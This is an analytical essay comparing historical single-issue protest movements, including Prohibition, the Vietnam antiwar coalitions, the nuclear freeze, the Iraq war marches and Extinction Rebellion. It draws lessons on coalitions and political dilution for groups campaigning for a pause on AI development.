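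Most alliances over AI are new and many have lasted only an afternoon, so a group that regrets one can just choose not to repeat it. Limits on an ally's tactics are also easier to apply than limits on its politics, because everyone can see whether a protester has chained himself to a door, while members of the same group may disagree about whether a partner's remark on immigration justifies leaving.

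A group could agree in advance on a few reasons to leave an alliance, such as a partner endorsing a candidate in the alliance's name or offering to drop the demand for a pause in exchange for another law. Either would change what the group appears to support. It is harder to decide whether to leave over what a partner says in its own name, because a group that left over every offensive opinion could not work with both left and right for long.

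## Earlier movements that held to one demand

The movements against alcohol, the Vietnam War and nuclear weapons each tried to keep a large, mixed American following focused on one demand. Each attracted partners with other aims and had to deal with politicians who adopted a weaker version of its demand.

### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League began in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 and became a national organisation two years later. It wanted laws banning the sale of alcohol, first in towns and counties and eventually across the country. Its strongest support came from Protestant churches, especially Methodist and Baptist ones. According to The Washington Times' *Anti-Saloon League*, the League cared how legislators voted, not whether they drank.

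The Prohibition Party, an older rival of the Anti-Saloon League, ran its own candidates and nearly always lost. The League instead offered its supporters' votes to any Republican or Democrat who would vote "dry", meaning for restrictions on alcohol. In a hypothetical district, a Republican expects to win by 5,200 votes to 4,800. If 300 of his voters care enough about alcohol to switch to a dry Democrat, the Democrat wins by 5,100 to 4,900. So 3% of the voters can decide a close election, which gives both candidates a reason to vote dry even if they drink.

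In 1905 the Anti-Saloon League campaigned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, and for his Democratic opponent, because Herrick had weakened a bill that let neighbourhoods ban saloons. Herrick lost, although Republicans won the other statewide offices. In December 1917 the House of Representatives approved the Prohibition amendment with the votes of 141 Democrats and 137 Republicans. Enough states had ratified it by January 1919, and Prohibition began a year later.

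The First World War and the new income tax helped the League. The war turned many Americans against brewers, who were often of German descent, and the tax made the federal government less dependent on taxing drink. But the two parties' support was almost equal, which is what the League's rule was meant to produce.

The method would be harder to use now. In *How to Save the World*, a 2024 paper on protest against nuclear weapons, the sociologist David Meyer warns that winning over one American party is now likely to turn the other against the movement. A pause group would also need voters who care enough about AI to change parties over it, but in 2025 few people ranked AI among their main worries.

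The League's rule also gave it no reason to refuse help from the Ku Klux Klan. The Klan of the 1920s was a mass organisation of white Protestants, hostile to Black people, Catholics, Jews and immigrants, and it strongly supported Prohibition. Its members raided bootleggers, either as sworn deputies or as vigilantes.

People have argued since the 1920s about how closely the Anti-Saloon League worked with the Ku Klux Klan. According to Pegram's *Hoodwinked* (2008), opponents of Prohibition, and later some historians of the Klan, said that the two cooperated directly in enforcing the law. League activists and historians of Prohibition denied this. Pegram found that because officials enforced Prohibition badly, some League staff formed informal ties with local Klans, and the League tolerated leaders who sympathised with the Klan, but he found no extensive and lasting cooperation.

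The League was short of money, and its monthly receipts fell by more than $10,000 between 1923 and 1924. Its national head, F. Scott McBride, was sometimes wary. In November 1924, after violence in an Illinois county where Klansmen had been fighting bootleggers, he told the state superintendent to look into an endorsement "pretty carefully" before acting. Others were less careful, including William Anderson, who had run the League in New York. He attacked the Catholic Church in public and later promoted a national alliance of Protestants. Catholics who supported Prohibition then had to defend the League against charges of bigotry.

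AmericanStudier (2023), a history blog, goes further than Pegram and describes the League and the Klan as allies throughout the 1920s. It cites the historian Howard Ball on Birmingham, Alabama, where a local journalist found it hard to tell the two organisations apart. Pegram is the better guide to the country as a whole because he used the League's own correspondence and looked at several states. The two groups may well have been closer in Birmingham than in most places. Garb (2017), in *Racism Runs Dry*, adds that in 1920 the Klan hired a publicity firm that had made its name raising money for the League. That doesn't show the two were allies, though the connection would have been awkward to explain.

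The League's reputation suffered, but it never had to add the Klan's other aims to its demand. A pause group that judged politicians only by their votes on AI would risk the same damage. It could reduce that risk with a separate rule about violence, like the one PauseAI US already has.

Politicians who vote for a law to keep their seats may do little to make it work. Governments never spent enough to enforce Prohibition properly, and the United States repealed it in 1933. If a legislature ratified an AI treaty under similar pressure, campaigners would still have to persuade it to pay for inspectors.

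### The movement against the Vietnam War

In March 1970 a coalition of antiwar groups in New England broke up over who could speak at a rally. A conference had voted to exclude "liberals, college presidents, big businessmen and other imperialists". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Peace Group Meeting Split On Speakers*, supporters of the Student Mobilization Committee asked the steering committee to reconsider, lost the vote and walked out.

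The national movement divided in a similar way. Its main coalition, the New Mobilization Committee to End the War, broke up in 1970, and The Harvard Crimson reported that two rival groups had replaced it.

| | National Peace Action Coalition (NPAC) | People's Coalition for Peace and Justice (PCPJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Immediate withdrawal from Southeast Asia | Withdrawal, plus action on racism, repression and poverty |
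| Leaders | Jerry Gordon, Don Gurewitz, Ruth Gage-Colby | Rennie Davis, David Dellinger |
| Main tactic | Large, peaceful, legal marches | Marches, lobbying and civil disobedience |

NPAC argued that a soldier, a trade unionist and a senator could all march for withdrawal even if they disagreed about everything else. In a leaflet for a march on 24 April 1971, archived by Washington Area Spark (1971), it called on the government to "end ALL U.S. military involvement in Southeast Asia IMMEDIATELY". It claimed the broadest coalition for total withdrawal the country had seen, and listed a movement of military officers who opposed the war among the contacts.

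PCPJ's leaders thought the war had the same causes as racism and repression at home. On that view, a movement that ended the war and changed nothing else would soon have another war to oppose. It would also have little to offer poor and Black Americans, who had other urgent problems. PCPJ started in September 1970 as the National Coalition Against War, Racism, and Repression. It also demanded freedom for all political prisoners, on a poster now for sale at DP Vintage Posters.

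In mid-February 1971 the two coalitions were planning separate demonstrations in Washington, eight days apart. A CIA report from that week, The Black Vault's *Demonstrations Scheduled for Spring 1971* (1971), linked NPAC to the Socialist Workers Party, a Trotskyist group, and PCPJ to the Communist Party. The CIA had its own reasons to look for communists among protesters, but the Socialist Workers Party did have a leading part in NPAC. Some of the people who insisted on a demand that senators could support were therefore revolutionaries who kept their much longer programme off the banners.

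On 2 March the coalitions agreed to sponsor the April march together, which The Harvard Crimson said ended months of divisive fighting. PCPJ gave up its own mass demonstration, planned for 2 May as the start of a week of disruptive civil disobedience. It still lobbied Congress in the last week of April and supported the blockades of 3 May, when protesters tried to stop traffic in Washington and police arrested about 7,000 people.

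A caption by the dealer DP Vintage Posters puts the turnout on 24 April at 500,000. This may have been the organisers' figure, since newspapers at the time reported about 200,000. Either way, it was one of the largest protests of the war. Nobody can say how many people each coalition brought, for the same reason that PauseAI UK can't divide up the London crowd. The blockades in May were much smaller, but many people who would join a legal march would never risk arrest, so the difference doesn't show that a longer list of demands puts people off.

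The coalitions handled their joint event well by marching together for withdrawal and holding PCPJ's other activities on separate days, so PCPJ's other causes competed less with the shared demand. The separation wasn't complete, because NPAC's leaflet also advertised a day without "business as usual" in early May, in memory of the students and Black residents killed by soldiers and police the year before in Kent, Jackson and Augusta.

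Some on the left criticized the march for being too respectable. *Lesson of the Washington demonstrations*, a 1971 article in the Marxists Internet Archive, complained that NPAC's leaders had accommodated liberals to win the endorsement of Senator Edmund Muskie. Muskie had backed Hubert Humphrey for president, and Humphrey had backed Lyndon Johnson's war. Muskie's support was a success for people who only wanted the war to end, but to those who blamed American society as a whole for the war, it suggested that the march had stopped threatening anybody.

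Politicians did more than PCPJ to weaken the demand. Richard Nixon had been withdrawing troops since 1969, so he could say he agreed with withdrawal while still fighting the war. He and NPAC disagreed over whether withdrawal should be immediate, and NPAC did not get its way. The last American combat troops left in March 1973, almost two years after the march. As fewer young men were drafted, fewer people had a personal reason to protest, and NPAC had no other demand to keep them involved.

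### The demand for a nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, thought peace groups needed a goal they could reach together. In mid-1979 she proposed two, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The groups already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. She told them that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, most Americans would agree.

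The campaign demanded a mutual halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Meyer explains that it had to be mutual because governments had found it fairly easy to defeat earlier peace campaigns by making people more afraid of a nuclear-armed enemy than of nuclear war. Under a freeze, limits on American weapons would apply only when similar limits applied to Soviet ones. The conditional pause addresses AI companies' fear of their competitors in the same way.

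Forsberg and a colleague wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984 in which the campaign would approach peace organisations first, then major interest groups, then the wider public, and would enter electoral politics last. Many of the campaign's leaders were pacifists and veterans of other protests, but they wanted ordinary Americans to feel at home in it. They turned down offers of office space from peace groups on the East Coast and put the headquarters in St. Louis.

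Local supporters didn't wait for the plan and, to the leaders' dismay, put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns. In the autumn of 1982 voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. Across polls in 1983, an average of 72% of respondents favoured it and 20% opposed it. The Catholic Church, the main union federation and the US Conference of Mayors all endorsed it, as did hundreds of national organisations, many of which had never taken a position on defence.

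A referendum protects a single demand better than a march does, because every voter answers yes or no to the same short text. Allies cannot add other demands to it on the day of the vote.

### The dispute before 12 June 1982

The largest event of the period was a march and rally in New York on 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament. A separate coalition, the June 12 Rally Committee, organised it, and the freeze campaign was one of many participants. The historian Vincent Intondi describes the planning in his HuffPost article *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima*. The National Black United Front, led by the Reverend Herbert Daughtry, joined other groups in a Third World and Progressive People's Coalition. This coalition wanted the United States to disarm unilaterally, stop its military aggression in Central America and end racism at home.

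Adding demands about Central America or racism would have diluted the freeze, but the demand for unilateral disarmament contradicted it, because the freeze was supposed to be mutual. A reporter who mistook that demand for the marchers' position would have told readers that they wanted America to disarm while the Soviet Union kept its weapons.

The argument was also about who would run the event. John Collins, whose group had helped found the committee, said that the peace movement was mostly white and middle class and "to a certain degree racist", because many of its members didn't know how to work with Black and other minority groups. David McReynolds of the War Resisters League said that the rally was not about civil rights or the brutalisation of poor Americans. Intondi presents this as criticism of letting Black groups march, although the words he quotes are about the rally's subject.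 Organisers could have given Black activists half the leadership or added to the demand, and neither change required the other.

Some of the leading organisers opposed a single-issue rally. Cora Weiss, who probably came up with the idea for the event, was asked that October whether disarmament should be a single issue. She answered, "Life is not a single issue," according to Intondi's article for the Arms Control Association. Leslie Cagan, the main organiser, who later helped lead the movement against the Iraq war, thought it obvious that campaigners should connect nuclear weapons with other military questions. The disagreement nearly prevented the rally, according to Maya Deutchman's report on a seminar by Intondi.

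Supporters of a broader rally won most of the argument about leadership. Ross (2025), reviewing Intondi's book on the rally, says their position "largely prevailed" and that African Americans made up more than half of the event's leadership. They seem to have won less on the wording. *Vincent J Intondi, Saving the World from Nuclear War* (Sinclair, 2023) lists a slogan against superpower intervention among the sticking points. The rally's theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", mentions neither intervention nor racism. The official call, quoted in The Daily Tar Heel (1982), was for a freeze, reductions in nuclear weapons and the transfer of military money to human needs. Writing in The Nation forty years later, one of the organisers recalled "serious struggles" and thought the coalition hadn't always made the best decisions.

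The dissenting coalition still got its message out by printing its own flyer for the day (UCLA Asian American Studies Center, *Flyer Regarding June 12th Rally on Unconditional U.S. Disarmament, June 12 1982*, 1982). The War Resisters League waited until two days after the rally to hold sit-ins at the UN missions of the five main nuclear powers, where police arrested nearly 2,000 people. The delay kept lawbreaking away from the mass rally, much as PCPJ's blockades had taken place after the April march.

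Police estimated that more than 750,000 people were in Central Park by mid-afternoon, and later estimates for the whole day reached a million. Time's *Flush with success, antinuclear groups still lack direction* described dozens of factions trying to "hitch a ride on the antinuclear bandwagon" for causes as different as day care and African development. The article said the movement's broad appeal might have become its greatest weakness, because it had so many constituents to please that it didn't know what to do next.

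The freeze campaign won nearly all its referendums later that year, so any confusion the rally caused about its demand didn't do much harm at the polls. The results don't measure what people understood from the rally, but they suggest that a campaign can take part in an event that dilutes its message and recover, provided it soon puts its own demand to the public in plain words.

### Benford's frame disputes

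In *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (Social Forces, 1993), the sociologist Robert Benford studied arguments like these inside the disarmament movement in Austin, Texas. A frame dispute is an argument between people on the same side about how to present their cause, and Benford distinguished three kinds.

| Kind of dispute | What people argue about | Example from the freeze |
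|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | What the problem is and what causes it | Is the arms race the problem, or a symptom of militarism and racism? |
| Prognostic | What should be done | A mutual freeze or unilateral disarmament? |
| Resonance | How to present the cause so that it persuades people | Will voters in the Midwest listen to a campaign based in New York? |

These examples are not Benford's, but they show why some alliances are easier than others. Two groups can disagree about causes and still march for the same thing, as Weiss and Forsberg could. They can settle an argument about language by changing the wording, as PauseAI UK's members tried to do with "techbro". When they disagree about the remedy, one has to give way or they need separate flyers.

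Meyer cites Benford's related point that organisers and authorities can use the same terms and mean very different things. Meyer's example is the campaign against antiballistic missiles, which are weapons for shooting down other missiles. Some opponents wanted to stop them to preserve the deterrent value of offensive weapons, while others hoped that stopping them would be a step towards ending the arms race. Both groups could celebrate the treaty that limited antiballistic missiles, but they would have disagreed at once about what to ask for next.

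### The freeze in Congress

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a resolution supporting the nuclear freeze. The campaign had called for the two superpowers to adopt a freeze, but the senators' resolution called for them to decide "when and how" to achieve one. A president could therefore spend years on that decision without violating the resolution.

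The House of Representatives passed its own version in the spring of 1983, after members spent weeks amending it. An amendment by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, would have ended the freeze if the two countries didn't follow it with arms reductions within a set time. The campaign wanted reductions too, but it wanted the freeze to hold while the two sides negotiated them. The resolution was also only advisory, so it couldn't stop the government from building weapons. Less than a month later, the House approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile, with the votes of many members who had just supported the freeze.

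These members could now tell peace campaigners they had voted for the freeze and other constituents they had voted for the missile. A voter who had signed the petition would have had to read the amendments to see how little the House had promised. A similar resolution failed in the Republican-controlled Senate. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Ronald Reagan won the election easily.

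Reagan had fought the freeze hard. He claimed in 1982 that foreign agents had helped to instigate it, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union was running the movement. But he also began to speak more gently. In April of that year he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them.

Meyer thinks officials' responses help to explain why movements decline. In his account, demands simple enough to fit on a placard bring a wide range of people together. Officials then change their language, reopen negotiations or pass something modest, and the danger seems less urgent. The most worried supporters want to continue, but people with other commitments leave. Campaigns also tend to falter when they have to work out the details of their main demand, and a mass movement is poorly suited to supervising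 an arms control negotiation.

Press coverage of the freeze fell quickly after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group. The superpowers never negotiated the freeze it had asked for, but in 1987 they agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles, and by the early 1990s both had stopped testing and cut their arsenals. Wittner calls this an important victory for the movement and argues that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took many of his ideas from peace campaigners. Meyer (2021) is more guarded, writing in *Froze and reversed the arms race (June 12)* that the outcome was "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible". The movement surely had some effect on both leaders, but Gorbachev also had good reasons of his own to spend less on weapons, including a failing economy.

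The Nation's *Remembering June 12* suggests that the antinuclear movement declined partly because it had succeeded, but says the full reasons may be unknowable. Moving the headquarters to St. Louis and dropping non-intervention helped the campaign win over the public, but neither step gave it control over what Congress did with the campaign's words.

### Allies and politicians

All three campaigns made demands that people could support for different and even opposing reasons, which meant leaving out things that some of their own organisers wanted. Forsberg left out non-intervention, and the socialists in NPAC left out socialism. The demands then weakened in different places.

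| Campaign | What kept the demand narrow | What allies did to it | What politicians did to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Saloon League | Judging politicians only by their votes on alcohol | Left it alone, but damaged the League's reputation | Passed Prohibition, then underfunded enforcement |
| NPAC | Marching only for immediate withdrawal | Promoted other causes, mostly on other days | Withdrew troops gradually |
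| Nuclear freeze | Asking only for a mutual halt | Added human needs and many smaller causes on 12 June | Passed an advisory resolution with a way out |

The allies' additions were easy to see because they appeared on banners and in speeches, and most were gone the next day. The politicians' changes were harder to spot because they were in amendments, timetables and budgets, and came when supporters thought they were winning. In the two later campaigns, these changes probably harmed the demand more than any ally did. The politicians granted the League's demand in full, and the trouble came afterwards.

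A pause group that spends months negotiating the wording of a joint banner could usefully spend as long on the wording of a bill. It would need to say which systems must stop, from what date and who checks, and to decide which of those points it could concede and still support the bill. It would also need to tell its members these terms in advance, so that they could see that a resolution asking governments to decide "when and how" to pause AI is much weaker than a pause.

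## Earlier movements that took on partners' causes or worked with opponents

The freeze campaign and NPAC left out causes that some of their organisers cared about, while the British movement against the Iraq war campaigned for a partner's cause as well as its own. In the United States, feminists and religious conservatives both wanted to get rid of pornography but distrusted each other too much to campaign together. An American antiwar movement later lost most of its marchers after the party it favoured won. Climate groups have split over racism and over Gaza.

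### Two slogans against the Iraq war

The demonstration in London on 15 February 2003, about a month before the invasion of Iraq, was probably the largest in British history. Organisers claimed two million people, and police estimated at least 750,000. *Don't Attack Iraq photo exhibition*, by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), names CND, the Stop the War Coalition and the Muslim Association of Britain as joint organisers. Stop the War and the Muslim Association had worked out how to share a march the previous autumn, after an argument about Palestine.

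Activists founded the Stop the War Coalition on 21 September 2001 to oppose the coming war in Afghanistan. Several of its leaders also sat on the central committee of the Socialist Workers Party, a British revolutionary group. According to Timothy Peace's *British Muslims and the anti-war movement*, Just Peace, a group of about ten people, did much of the early work of bringing Muslims into the movement. They handed out leaflets at mosques, and on 18 November 2001 they arranged for protesters in Trafalgar Square to break the Ramadan fast together. They wanted Muslims to march among everyone else rather than in a separate block.

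In 2002 the coalition's leaders looked for a partner that could reach Muslims across the country. The Muslim Association of Britain had no more than 400 members, but that April it had called a demonstration over Israel's military operation in the Jenin refugee camp. It told police to expect 5,000 people, and more than 100,000 came, according to the association's media director, Anas al-Tikriti.

The association had already declined to join the coalition, partly because the left ran it. Al-Tikriti told Peace that he couldn't have brought out 200,000 Muslims under a socialist or trade union banner. So the association became a co-organiser instead, which let it keep its own name and leaflets.

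The two organisations held their first joint march on 28 September 2002. The association wanted the march to focus on Palestine, while the coalition wanted slogans only against an attack on Iraq. They settled on the slogan "No war in Iraq, justice for Palestine". They still disagreed about which cause mattered more, so the association's leaflets put Palestine first and the coalition's put Iraq first. The association also wanted to call the event the "One million march", but the coalition refused because a turnout below a million would have been humiliating.

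That was wise, because every estimate of the crowd fell well short. The Week's *Antiwar, pro-Palestine protest* reported more than 150,000 people. *No to the Bush-Blair War*, an account by Phil Hearse, a left-wing participant, gave 350,000, and Peace gave half a million. openDemocracy estimated at least 250,000 and cited reports that 100,000 marchers were Muslim. If both figures are right, up to 40% of the crowd was Muslim. Many of them might have come to a march about Iraq alone, but the association's turnout in April suggests that Palestine was a strong draw.

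The alliance had several critics. British Jewish groups were dismayed that the antiwar movement identified so closely with the Palestinian cause, and Muslim groups answered that the two issues were inseparable. A small socialist group, the Alliance for Workers' Liberty, called the association right-wing, and some members of CND also opposed working with it. The coalition's press officer, Mike Marqusee, later said that people who questioned the link "were castigated as Islamophobes".

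Some Muslims also objected. The association's founders were mostly Arab and drew loosely on the ideas of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, while most British Muslims have South Asian roots. Secular Muslim groups felt the coalition had passed them over. The association's leaders also had to persuade their own members that Islam allowed them to campaign with non-Muslims.

None of this seems to have kept many people away in February, when the crowd was several times larger. But an invasion was close by then, so the growth doesn't show that the Palestine slogan helped. The slogan did make the message less focused. The music site Drowned in Sound listed posters presenting the march as anti-war, pro-Palestinian, pro-democracy, pro-UN and anti-American.

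Even so, hardly anyone can have misunderstood the main demand. Tony Blair, the prime minister, addressed the marchers directly in a speech that morning, and BBC News reports that he talked about the consequences of not confronting Iraq. The war had been in the news for months, and calling for justice for Palestine didn't contradict the demand to leave Iraq alone. By contrast, some partners on the 1982 nuclear march wanted unilateral disarmament, which contradicted the demand for a freeze. A pause group has to explain its demand to people who have never heard of it, so a second slogan would probably do it more harm than it did the Stop the War Coalition.

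Blair joined the invasion of Iraq anyway, and the marches shrank. When the same three organisations marched in March 2004, police counted about 25,000 people, according to the socialist site WSWS (2004), though the organisers claimed more than twice that. The Muslim Association of Britain doubled its membership through the campaign, but by the end of 2005 the leaders who had made the alliance had lost control of the association, and they later had to start a new group. Their cause, Palestine, did better. Shabbir Lakha argues in *We cannot forget February 15's connection to Palestine* that Britain's large Palestine solidarity movement grew out of the antiwar marches.

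### Feminists and conservatives against pornography

The Muslim Association and the Stop the War Coalition disagreed about priorities and religion but were willing to organise a march together. Some groups with a common goal won't do even that. *Rethinking Coalitions* (2014), by the American sociologist Nancy Whittier, sorts relationships between movements by how compatible their beliefs and identities are and by whether they work together.

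| | Compatible beliefs | Neutral towards each other | Opposed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work towards a shared goal | Coalition | Pragmatic coalition | Collaborative adversarial movements |
| No direct interaction | Spillover | Disengaged | Détente |
| Work against each other | Niche competitors | Pragmatic opponents | Opposing movements |

Spillover means movements influence each other without acting together, and niche competitors are rivals within the same movement. Whittier focused mainly on collaborative adversarial movements, which share one goal but oppose each other on most other issues. They rarely share money or form joint committees, and they often hide their contacts, because their supporters may see cooperation as betrayal. Sanders and Bannon, who spoke at the same event but made separate plans, are close to this type.

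Whittier's example is the American campaign against pornography in the 1980s. Feminists in the campaign argued that pornography degraded women and encouraged rape, and many wanted women to be able to sue its makers and sellers. Religious conservatives thought it corrupted sexual morality and the family, and wanted more prosecutions under obscenity law. The feminists opposed obscenity law because it took no account of harm to women.

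At first, feminists and conservatives protested separately. Feminists led tours of New York's red-light district, while conservatives picketed 7-Eleven shops that sold pornographic magazines. Whittier found no coverage in either movement's press of the other's protests.

Feminist and conservative opponents of pornography came into contact after 1983, when the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a city ordinance that defined pornography as a violation of women's civil rights. In Minneapolis, local feminists campaigned for it with support from Democrats and liberal Republicans. The council passed it, but the mayor vetoed it. Conservatives dominated the campaign in Indianapolis a few months later. Beulah Coughenour, an antifeminist Republican, sponsored the ordinance there, and the Moral Majority, a Christian conservative organisation, helped fill the council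 chamber for the vote.

MacKinnon was the only feminist involved in Indianapolis. She helped word the ordinance, testified and organised witnesses, but stayed behind the scenes, and some council members assumed she was a conservative. Both women took a risk by cooperating. Coughenour told a journalist that working with radical feminists was "very dangerous", and MacKinnon had to defend herself repeatedly to other feminists. Indianapolis adopted the ordinance in 1984, but the courts soon struck it down as unconstitutional.

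The two sides stopped collaborating when the campaign moved to Washington, but they still testified before the same bodies, including a commission on pornography that reported to Attorney General Edwin Meese in 1986.

| | Antipornography feminists | Antipornography conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses in Congress, 1981–1991 | 13 | 13 |
| Those speaking for an organisation | 4 | 12 |
| Witnesses before the Meese Commission | 11 | 16 |
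| Those speaking for an organisation | 5 | 16 |

The feminists got a reasonable amount of time to speak, but much less power. Most came as individuals, because the big women's organisations were divided over pornography and stayed away. The conservatives came from large organisations that dealt with Congress regularly, and they had allies on the commission, including James Dobson, who led the Christian group Focus on the Family.

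Conservatives also borrowed the feminists' language, though the feminists never borrowed the conservatives' arguments. Between about 1984 and 1988, some conservatives told officials that pornography harmed women. In 1987 Alan Sears, who had been the commission's executive director, listed sexual harassment at work among the harms, along with divorce, promiscuity and masturbation. His remedy was to enforce the existing obscenity laws. A year later he spoke about men who caught diseases in adult bookshops and infected their families.

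The conservatives' policy won. The Justice Department prosecuted more obscenity cases, and the bills before Congress would have extended obscenity law to child pornography, telephone services and other new media. Religious conservative groups filed 11 briefs in the eight Supreme Court cases on pornography between 1981 and 1991. Feminist groups filed none, because they opposed most of the measures at issue.

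Whittier thinks policy in such relationships tends to follow the stronger side, which fits this case well. Still, the feminists would have lost even if they had not worked with conservatives. Judges had blocked the feminists' own law, and many other feminists opposed it because they thought it threatened free speech and sexual freedom. Cooperation probably hurt the campaigners' reputation more than their legislative efforts.

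A pause group could easily end up in the feminists' position. Suppose it helps a much larger child-safety campaign by testifying that companies can't control their models. A senator might then repeat that testimony in support of a bill that would require checks on users' ages but do nothing about AI training.

Whittier's 2018 book *Frenemies* extended this research to campaigns against child sexual abuse and to the Violence Against Women Act. Child protection seems to have been easier to agree on than pornography in general. In the Supreme Court cases, only four ideologically neutral organisations filed briefs for tougher measures, and all four dealt with child pornography.

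Bill Clinton signed the Violence Against Women Act in 1994. *Unlikely Alliances*, a page from Whittier's employer, Smith College, credits the law to an alliance between feminists and conservatives. According to Smith College's *Prof Whittier Uniting Foes Through Shared Goals*, the two groups found common ground only after people had accepted violence against women as a matter of criminal justice. A conservative senator could vote to punish violent men without agreeing with feminists about why men are violent. Feminists got a landmark law, but treating the violence as a criminal justice matter left out much of their case.

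### Antiwar Democrats after Obama's victory

Feminists who worked with conservatives knew that these allies might leave. The same risk was less obvious in the American movement against the Iraq war, because many marchers sincerely opposed the war and also belonged to a party that was about to win power.

The social scientists Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed thousands of antiwar protesters between 2004 and 2010 and believe it was the largest survey of participants in any American movement, according to Marcetic's *Who Killed the Antiwar Movement?* (2018). Their paper on the movement's decline, *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), draws on 5,398 of the questionnaires. They collected these at nearly 30 major protests, according to IVN's *Antiwar movement revitalized independents and third party groups* (2011).

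The movement collapsed while the wars went on. Democrats won Congress in 2006 and Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008, but he kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. The biggest rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people in 2007 but only hundreds by 2009, according to a passage from the researchers' book in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*. According to the book, movement leaders also stopped organising lobbying days just when Congress was most likely to listen.

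Heaney and Rojas (2015), in *Party in the Street*, conclude that Democratic victories and dislike of George W. Bush contributed more to the antiwar movement's collapse than any change in foreign policy. Many Democrats had marched partly because they opposed a Republican president, and they left once their party had won. Truthdig's *Democrats Abandon the Anti-War Movement* reports that Democrats fell from 37% of participants in January 2009 to 19% that November, while members of third parties rose from 16% to 34%.

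These percentages also suggest that Democrats weren't the only people who left. If 1,000 people had attended in January and every third-party member had still been marching in November, the numbers in the table would fit the survey.

| | January 2009 | November 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 370 | 89 | −76% |
| Members of third parties | 160 | 160 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 470 | 221 | −53% |
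| Total | 1,000 | 470 | −53% |

More than half of the people in neither group would also have left, and the share would be higher if some third-party members had dropped out too. Many of the people in neither group may have liked Obama without being Democrats, or lost interest as the marches got smaller. Different protests also attract different crowds, so two surveys can't settle the question. But Democrats left fastest, which supports the main finding.

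The antiwar movement wasn't unusually partisan. According to the book, as quoted by Econlib (2015), the later Tea Party movement was much closer to the Republicans than the antiwar movement was to the Democrats. Occupy Wall Street, a later movement against inequality, was less close to the Democrats than the antiwar movement was.

The antiwar movement's organisers could have asked marchers earlier whether they would still come under a Democratic president. No rule about wording could have protected the movement, because its demand never changed, and the organisers neither could have kept Democrats away nor would have wanted to. AI groups could ask their own protesters the same question now, since Democrats take over the House in January 2027 and some protesters may be there mainly because they dislike Trump and the billionaires around him.

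### Extinction Rebellion's fourth demand

Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that one of Pull the Plug's founders helped start, began in Britain in 2018. It demanded that governments tell the truth about the climate, cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025, and let a citizens' assembly decide how. American activists founded their own branch late that year, and its local chapters soon voted to add a fourth demand.

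The new demand was for a "just transition" away from fossil fuels. Extinction Rebellion NYC's *Our demands* gives priority to the most vulnerable people and calls for Indigenous sovereignty, legal rights for ecosystems, and reparations for Black people, Indigenous people, people of colour and poor communities. Supporters therefore had to agree with much more than an emissions target.

The change brought in people the group wanted. Cherri Foytlin, a Diné and Latina activist who had fought a pipeline in Louisiana, told VICE in *A Debate Over Racism Has Split One of the World's Most Famous Climate Groups* that she wouldn't have joined without it. She became a member of the national team. Another member, Bea Ruiz, called the demand both morally right and the only approach that would work.

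Other activists thought the demand would drive people away. Some tried to have it removed, and local chapters expelled them for refusing to compromise. In the spring of 2020 they helped found a separate group, Extinction Rebellion America. One of its founders, Jonathan Logan, wanted a "big tent" with room for a Trump-supporting wheat farmer in Nebraska, if he accepted climate science and was willing to act. Logan also told VICE, "If we don't solve climate change, Black lives don't matter." He meant that the climate came first, but the remark fit poorly with his aim of welcoming everyone.

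The new group had its own fourth demand. Its Chicago chapter, Extinction Rebellion Bald Eagles, lists it online as "One people, one planet, one future" and asks the government to work for global net zero by 2030 "on the basis of equity". Even activists who had left over an added demand apparently felt they needed to say something about fairness.

The split quickly became a fight over resources. The original group, Extinction Rebellion US, called its rival a "non-affiliated splinter group" in *XR US National Team's Statement on XR America* (2020). It said that the British branch's technical team had given the splinter group access to a mailing list of more than 46,000 people without its knowledge, and blamed fraud by one of the rival's supporters. It also said that the splinter group had then used the list to recruit and raise money. Relations with the British branch were already poor. In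 March, on the podcast Clearing the FOG (2020), Foytlin and Ruiz had accused it of undermining their work on justice.

Polls gave Logan limited encouragement. A Yale survey cited by VICE found that 11% of Republicans supported nonviolent civil disobedience over the climate and 7% would consider taking part, compared with about 30% of Democrats. Extinction Rebellion believed it needed only 3.5% of the population, so 7% of Republicans would have been a valuable addition, but people who would consider breaking the law seldom do it. The climate writer Wen Stephenson said that conservatives who would support policies on the necessary scale "don't exist".

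Stephenson's argument is less persuasive for AI because prominent conservatives have already signed a call to ban superintelligence. A pause group that added a demand for reparations would be giving up existing allies, not mostly potential ones as Extinction Rebellion was.

Extinction Rebellion had the same argument in Britain later in 2020. In an informal poll of more than 1,500 members, nearly 80% favoured adding a demand on racial justice, according to The Nation's *Extinction Rebellion's Long Overdue Reckoning With Race*. An affiliate that supported the change ran the poll, and one of the affiliate's members admitted it was flawed. Some local groups adopted the demand, but the national organisation had not done so by that autumn.

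Extinction Rebellion US still has four demands, but two have changed. The group spent its first years arguing about the fourth, on justice. By August 2026 the version on its website was a single sentence about prioritising the most vulnerable people, with no mention of reparations or indigenous sovereignty. The second demand had changed from net zero emissions by 2025 to halving emissions by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050. Nothing suggests that the justice demand caused this change, and the 2025 deadline had to be replaced once that year was over.

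### Fridays for Future and Gaza

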